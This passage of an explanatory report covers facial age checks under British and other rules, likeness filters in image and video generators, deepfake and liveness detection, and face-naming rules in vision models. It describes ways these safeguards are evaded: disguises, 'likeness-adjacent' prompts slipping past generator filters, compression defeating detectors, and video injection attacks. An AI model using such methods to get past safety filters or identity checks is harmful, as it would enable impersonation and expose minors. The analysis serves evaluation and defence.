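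A buffer would also help here. If officials treated an estimate as evidence of adulthood only when it reached 25, few 16-year-olds in the example would be at risk of being classed as adults. But the ages of most 20-year-olds would remain in doubt, and officials couldn't settle them by asking for a passport. They would need some other assessment, or have to accept that some adults will receive places meant for children.

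### What the rules require

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that display pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Social media and other services that children are likely to use must also have such checks if they allow certain harmful material. These duties took full effect in July 2025. Ofcom's guidance requires the checks to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Ofcom says facial age estimation can meet these criteria, but a user's own statement of age cannot.

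Robustness means that a method works in actual use as well as in the laboratory. Some services told Ofcom that they had tested their checks with different devices, cameras or lighting, but few could show systematic testing under real conditions. In its list of improvements, Ofcom asks services to use a buffer and liveness detection, and to monitor performance. The list doesn't include tests on faces with make-up, false beards or drawn features.

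Other jurisdictions are no more specific. Shen and colleagues reviewed the rules in early 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Main rule |
|---|---|
| EU | The Digital Services Act requires age-appropriate design, and countries including France, Spain and Italy are trying out age estimation |
| Australia | A 2024 law bans under-16s from social media platforms and requires age checks |
| United States | More than 20 states require age checks for pornography or social media, while the Kids Online Safety Act was still a proposal in Congress |

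They found that neither these frameworks nor Britain's sets a minimum standard for resisting deliberate deception. A supplier can therefore meet the rules without testing its estimator on altered faces. In a post that Biometric Update quotes, Tombs wrote that social media companies in Australia have to make "reasonable efforts" and needn't keep out every child.

Shen and colleagues want buyers to test age estimators on altered faces before choosing one. According to Biometric Update's *AVPA says OSA launch successful but regulation deployments need refining*, the AVPA, an industry trade body, has called for minimum British standards for liveness detection and for detecting injection attacks, in which someone feeds false video directly into the system. Neither standard would necessarily cover a child who appears live on camera with a drawn-on beard.

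Britain's next age limit will be harder to enforce by estimating age from faces. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on under-16s using certain social media services, and it expects the ban to take effect in spring 2027. Biometric Update's *UK peers slam Ofcom refusal to require biometric age estimation* reports that Ofcom declined in 2024 to recommend checks that distinguish between children of different ages, because it had seen limited independent evidence that they worked well enough. The government has since asked Ofcom to assess how services could establish that someone is over 16.

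A buffer would be particularly awkward at this age. If the limit were 19, three years above the legal minimum, a 17-year-old whose estimates average 17 would get an estimate below it about 75% of the time, again assuming a spread of 3 years. That 17-year-old is legally old enough to use the service but, as Ofcom notes, can't prove it with a credit card.

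## Do filters against impersonation fail because of the cues they use?

Filters against impersonation sometimes fail because of the cues they use, but those cues are rarely the spacing or features of a face. The best-measured failures are in deepfake detectors, which look for traces that software leaves in a picture and do badly when the software changes. Filters that recognise identity have another weakness, because a face can show who is in a video but not whether the video is genuine or whether that person agreed to it.

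| Filter | What it has to decide | Main cues |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness filter in an image or video generator | Would the result depict a real person without permission? | Words in the request, faces in uploaded or finished pictures |
| Likeness matching on a platform | Does an upload show someone who has enrolled? | Identity |
| Deepfake or morph detector | Did software make or alter the picture? | Traces of synthesis or blending |
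| Liveness check | Is a real person in front of the camera now? | Depth, motion, signs of a tampered camera feed |

### Blocking a likeness before anyone sees it

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, one program checks the user's request before a picture is generated, and another checks uploaded pictures and then the finished picture. If the request names a politician, the first program can refuse it without processing a face. Facial cues matter when the user uploads a photograph, or when a request without a name produces a recognisable person.

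OpenAI measured the two kinds of check separately in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). It used requests designed to produce forbidden pictures, and counted how many of the resulting forbidden pictures each check would have caught. In thinking mode, the model reasons and can use tools before it draws:

| Check | Standard mode (685 forbidden pictures) | Thinking mode (464 forbidden pictures) |
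|---|---|---|
| On the request | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| On the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Either | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In standard mode, the picture check caught 129 forbidden pictures that the request check missed, so a filter that checked only the words would have let them through. The request check caught 60 that the picture check missed. In thinking mode, the model turned more of the harmful requests into harmless pictures, so the lower rates there don't mean that users would see more forbidden pictures. In both modes, fewer than 1% of all the generated pictures were forbidden ones that got past both checks.

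These figures cover everything OpenAI forbids, including violence and sexual content. The newer system card has a mixed category that is a little closer to impersonation, which includes compromising depictions of real people, religious figures and attempts to trick the model. The main new model would have shown users a forbidden picture for 1.64% of the test requests in this category, compared with 2.08% for its predecessor, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI gives no separate rate for likenesses and doesn't explain how its checks recognise a real person, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks rely on spacing, features, hair or a caption.

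Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* for the video generator Veo list a "Celebrity" filter category, which blocks photorealistic depictions of prominent people unless Google has approved the customer's project. Such a filter can protect only people it can recognise. Anna isn't famous, so a user could probably upload her photograph without triggering it.

### Asking for consent

A filter that refuses all realistic faces doesn't need to recognise anyone. ByteDance adopted this rule for its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, after an outcry over a feature that produced a person's voice from a photograph of their face. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that the company stopped accepting realistic pictures of people as references, and that its apps began asking users to record their own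 face and voice live. The filter only has to detect a face and judge whether it looks real, and first-order configuration may be enough for detection. Sixth Tone describes the rule more narrowly, as a block on celebrities' faces, which would require identity cues.

A ban on all realistic faces also stops Anna from using her own photograph. Comfy Org's *Unlock Seedance2.0 real human video generation* describes an exception for customers of a ByteDance partner. A person passes a liveness check that takes less than 30 seconds, and ByteDance then registers both the person and the photograph. To prevent impersonation, the software must also compare the live face with the photograph. Otherwise, Beth could pass the liveness check herself and register a picture of Anna. This comparison is face verification, so it has the same weaknesses, including that a morph of two people's faces can match both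 of them.

Google's personal avatars make this substitution harder. *Create, use & manage your avatar* requires the account holder to record a live selfie and a voice sample instead of choosing a photograph. The eyes, nose and mouth must be visible, without sunglasses, a mask or a hat, and the user must turn their head when told to. Google also restricts each avatar in its video editor to the account holder's own likeness.

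OpenAI used a much weaker check in Sora, a video app that it closed in April 2026. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that users could upload photographs of friends and family after declaring that they had permission. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to the resulting videos, but the declaration involved no facial cue, and Beth could pass the check by lying.

### Lookalikes and caricatures

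The cues a likeness filter uses should matter most when a picture resembles someone but isn't an exact copy. To get past the filter, a forger needs a face that people recognize as that person but the software doesn't.

A recogniser that works well for identity checks may be a poor likeness filter for this reason. The network that Noyes and colleagues tested rejected every impersonator, including those whose disguises fooled people. That is useful for a bank checking identities, but a likeness filter using the same network and threshold would have missed all of them. Lowering the threshold would catch more impersonators but also block more people who happen to resemble a celebrity.

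Caricatures are harder to predict. Suppose the average face has the embedding (0, 0, 0) and Anna's is (2, 1, 2). A caricature that exaggerated all her differences from the average by half would have the embedding (3, 1.5, 3). Its cosine similarity to Anna is

(6 + 1.5 + 6) / (3 × 4.5) = 1

so the filter would treat it as a perfect match, because the caricature has changed only the length of the embedding and not its direction. A real caricaturist exaggerates a few features much more than the rest and replaces skin with ink or paint, which would probably change the direction too.

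The available evidence on partial likenesses is anecdotal. The Next Web (2026) reports that testers used creative requests to get "likeness-adjacent" characters, which evoked a real person or a copyrighted figure, past Seedance's filters. The report doesn't establish whether the filters misclassified the faces or found no forbidden name in the text.

Filters may also block images they should allow. In *Request for Allowlist*, an app developer complains that Veo's celebrity filter often rejects original characters and stylised figures. The developer has an interest in getting the filter removed, and the complaint gives no error rate. If the complaint is accurate, the filter blocks pictures outside Google's rule, which covers only photorealistic depictions. The developer also mentions rejected text descriptions, so something other than a face may have triggered some of the blocks.

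A better test would start with photographs of people the filter is known to protect. The experimenter would exaggerate the spacing between facial features in one set and the features themselves in another, keeping both sets equally recognisable to people, and add unrelated lookalikes as a control. If the filter missed many more faces with altered features than with altered spacing, its reliance on features would be a weakness.

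Even if a filter recognised every caricature, developers would still have to decide which ones to allow, because caricature is an old form of political satire. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay about the launch rules for a new AI product, acknowledges that public figures are a difficult case when news, satire and the interests of the person depicted overlap. It argues that developers should also consider the good uses that a rule prevents. But other people's creative freedom may be little comfort to somebody whose face appears in a humiliating fake.

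### Searching uploads for enrolled faces

A platform can also look for likenesses after someone has made them. YouTube lets adults enrol with a government ID and a short video of their face, and uses videos from their own channels as further references for their appearance. The software searches newly uploaded videos for each enrolled face. The enrolled person reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video.

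The results can include genuine footage, such as a clip from Anna's own channel that someone else has uploaded, because the software uses identity as its cue, and a real video of Anna and a good fake both show her identity. The match narrows the search, but a person has to judge what is fake. Removal isn't automatic either, since YouTube allows parody and satire, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).

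Rare errors also add up when the software searches so many videos. If it compared Anna with 10 million faces a day at a false match rate of one in a million, it would send her about 10 videos of strangers every day. If it also found two fakes of her, only two of the roughly 12 results would be useful. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fakes, especially blurred ones or those with a partial likeness. YouTube publishes no error rates on its help page.

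Meta reduces this problem by looking for other evidence before it compares faces. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024), classifiers examine the text, images and video of every advertisement. If an advertisement looks like a scam and seems to contain a public figure at risk of being impersonated this way, the software compares the face with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. Meta blocks the advertisement if the face matches and it also determines that the advertisement is a scam. A match alone would not be enough to identify a scam, because a genuine endorsement can contain the same face. AAP's *Meta uses facial recognition to spot scam celebrity ads* reports that Meta has extended the system to Britain and the EU.

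Because the face comparison runs only after an advertisement has raised suspicion, it can't catch a scam that raised none. But scammers are limited in how much they can alter the face, because people must still recognise the celebrity for the advertisement to work. Replacing the eyes or adding a false beard might prevent a match, but it might also spoil the scam. Small calculated changes to the pixels could be a greater danger, because the celebrity would stay recognisable.

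The main objection to likeness matching concerns privacy. By May 2026 YouTube had made all adults eligible to enrol, although not everyone had access yet. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reports that critics worry the system could normalise handing biometric data to large platforms. YouTube can keep an enrolled person's face template for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they withdraw consent. To find enrolled people, it also has to scan other faces in new videos, including children's, though it says it discards those scans immediately. YouTube expanded the system to politicians and journalists in March to protect public debate, where it considers the risk of impersonation particularly high.

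### Why detectors miss new fakes

A deepfake detector has to use signs of how the picture was made, because a successful face swap already has the right identity cues. It doesn't need to identify the person shown.

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) describes one detector trained to find four such signs: a visible blending boundary, mismatched colours, unusual fine detail, and facial landmarks that don't fit together. The landmarks come closest to configuration, but the detector uses them to check whether the swapped face fits the head beneath it, not whether the distances between its features match Anna's.

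Pirogov and Artemev made more than 500,000 face swaps with two popular programs and tested six detectors. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60% at separating fakes from genuine pictures, and the worst scored 50%, no better than guessing. Compressing the pictures or sharpening them with a face-enhancement program could make detection significantly worse. Both changes can remove the evidence while leaving the person recognisable. An enhancement program redraws skin and edges, so it may cover the blending boundary that a detector has learned to find. (Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, which sells identity verification and has a commercial interest in showing that free detectors are inadequate.)

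In *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023), ordinary video compression lowered one detector's accuracy from 98% to 61.2%. Compression left the eyes and mouths in place but removed the fine detail the detector relied on.

Newer generators cause a further difficulty because they create the whole scene, leaving no border between a pasted face and an original picture. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected 271 real videos of people speaking and 2,420 generated ones from seven recent systems. All nine detectors they tested had learned from an older collection of manipulated faces. The table gives the AUC of three of them, in percent:

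| Detector | Older types of fake | New generators |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 |
| GenD-PE | 89.9 | 69.7 |

DFD-FCG, which is designed to focus on the parts of the face, lost the most. Focusing on the eyes and mouth helps little if the detector has learned to look for the wrong traces there. Another detector had an AUC of only 13.6% on videos from the generator Grok Imagine. It usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos, so its cue was misleading as well as weak.

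The new videos did contain usable evidence. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on videos from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo, and tested it in different settings. Its AUC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Google's Veo, although neither generator was in its training data. Its performance on Kling videos didn't improve, and retraining on a different generator lowered the average across all the systems. Old training material therefore explains much of the failure, but adding new material doesn't reliably fix it.

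People also did badly, though not quite as badly as the main figure suggests. In 232 sessions, volunteers recognised 52.6% of the generated videos as fake, which Shykula and colleagues describe as barely above chance. But the volunteers called only 24.0% of the real videos fake, whereas someone guessing would call real and generated videos fake equally often. The two rates correspond to a *d′* of 0.77, or an AUC of about 71% under the usual bell-curve assumption, roughly level with the best detector.

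Volunteers called one generator's videos fake 25.2% of the time, almost the same rate as for real videos, so they apparently saw no difference. Three detectors nevertheless reached AUCs of 79.5% to 83.8% on that generator's videos. They must have used traces that people couldn't see, so the spacing and features that people perceive in a face can't explain the detectors' success.

A detector can also score well on a test collection because of accidental differences between the fakes and the genuine videos, such as different kinds of compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) describes an audit that trains a simple classifier on the output of a general model that was not trained to detect fakes. If this classifier does well, a detector could do well on the same collection without learning much about forgery. The paper also cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's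 apparent progress to such shortcuts.

Detectors do similarly poorly on fakes that people have circulated. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on material from social media in 2024, in which open detectors lost about half their AUC. A detector with an AUC of 96% would fall to about 48%, which is no better than guessing. No commercial system in that test reached 90% accuracy.

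General models are not a dependable substitute for specialised detectors. *LOGER* (2026) tested both on badly degraded pictures and reports AUCs of 43% for GPT-5.2, 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 74% for an existing specialised detector. Developers have since released stronger models. In other tests, frontier models were better than young adults at spotting generated portraits, but those portraits may have kept evidence that degradation removed from the pictures in *LOGER*.

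Morph detectors that compare a passport picture with a trusted new photograph are a partial exception, because they can also use identity cues.

A generator can also mark its own output, so nobody has to infer the origin from how the picture looks. OpenAI adds a signed record of origin and an invisible watermark to images from ChatGPT Images 2.5. Google checks whether its own AI made a picture before accepting a complaint about a stolen likeness, and separately asks the person complaining for a selfie and a liveness check. Evidence of a picture's origin doesn't establish anyone's identity, so the two need separate checks. Watermarks don't help if the generator doesn't add them or someone removes them.

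### Depth, motion and the camera feed

A liveness check often uses the arrangement of a face to detect depth rather than to recognize the person. Suppose Anna's eyes are 60 mm apart and the tip of her nose is 30 mm in front of them. When she turns her head by 30 degrees, her eyes appear 52 mm apart and the tip of her nose shifts sideways by 15 mm, so that it appears 11 mm from one eye and 41 mm from the other, measured horizontally. If Beth turns a flat photograph of Anna by the same angle, the nose stays midway, 26 mm from each eye (ignoring perspective). This difference in spacing shows whether the face has depth, regardless of whose face it is.

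This is one reason a service may use an active check, such as asking users to turn their heads. A passive check requires no particular movement and examines the picture for signs such as the texture of a screen. The age-estimation supplier Privately told Biometric Update that it uses both. A video of Anna turning her head shows the right changes in spacing, so to reject it, the software must give an unpredictable instruction or detect the screen.

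The international standard for this kind of defence is ISO/IEC 30107, which calls it presentation attack detection. The standard covers what someone presents to the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Testing has to measure both the attacks that the software accepts and the real users it rejects, because software could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

To pass the certification test mentioned earlier, run by the laboratory iBeta, software must catch every photo attack, but the number of attempts limits what a pass proves. Software that misses one photograph in 100 still has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row, if the attempts are independent. Attackers may also use materials that the laboratory didn't try.

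An injection attack feeds false video to the software without using the camera. If the video shows Anna's face swapped onto Beth's in real time, Beth can follow the software's instructions and the swapped face can move with realistic depth. Better measurements of the eyes and nose wouldn't solve this. The software has to establish that the video came from the device's camera or find traces of the swap, and looking for traces has the same weaknesses as deepfake detectors.

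### Refusing to name a stranger

Some vision-language models follow a rule against naming private people from their faces. The main argument for the rule is privacy, since a stranger could otherwise photograph a woman on a train and learn who she is. A search through millions of faces would also produce false matches, which could link her to someone else's history.

The rule also withholds useful information from some users. A blind user, for example, might want to know which friend is in a photograph, which a sighted person could see at a glance. One compromise is to let users enrol people who consent, although this again requires storing biometric data.

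A rule about faces can't fully protect identity, because the rest of the picture may identify someone. A person might be wearing a name badge, or standing outside a small shop that lists its only employee online. The model could then name them even if their face were covered. Forbidding it to read badges and signs would prevent this, but would also stop it from answering many harmless questions.

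It can be equally hard to tell whether a model has obeyed the rule. A model that names Anna and cites her badge may still have recognised her face, because its stated reasons don't reliably show which cues it used. An experimenter could test this by showing the model the same scene with Anna's face hidden, then with a stranger's face in its place. If the model named Anna both times, the context was enough to identify her. If it named her only when her own face was visible, it had used the face.
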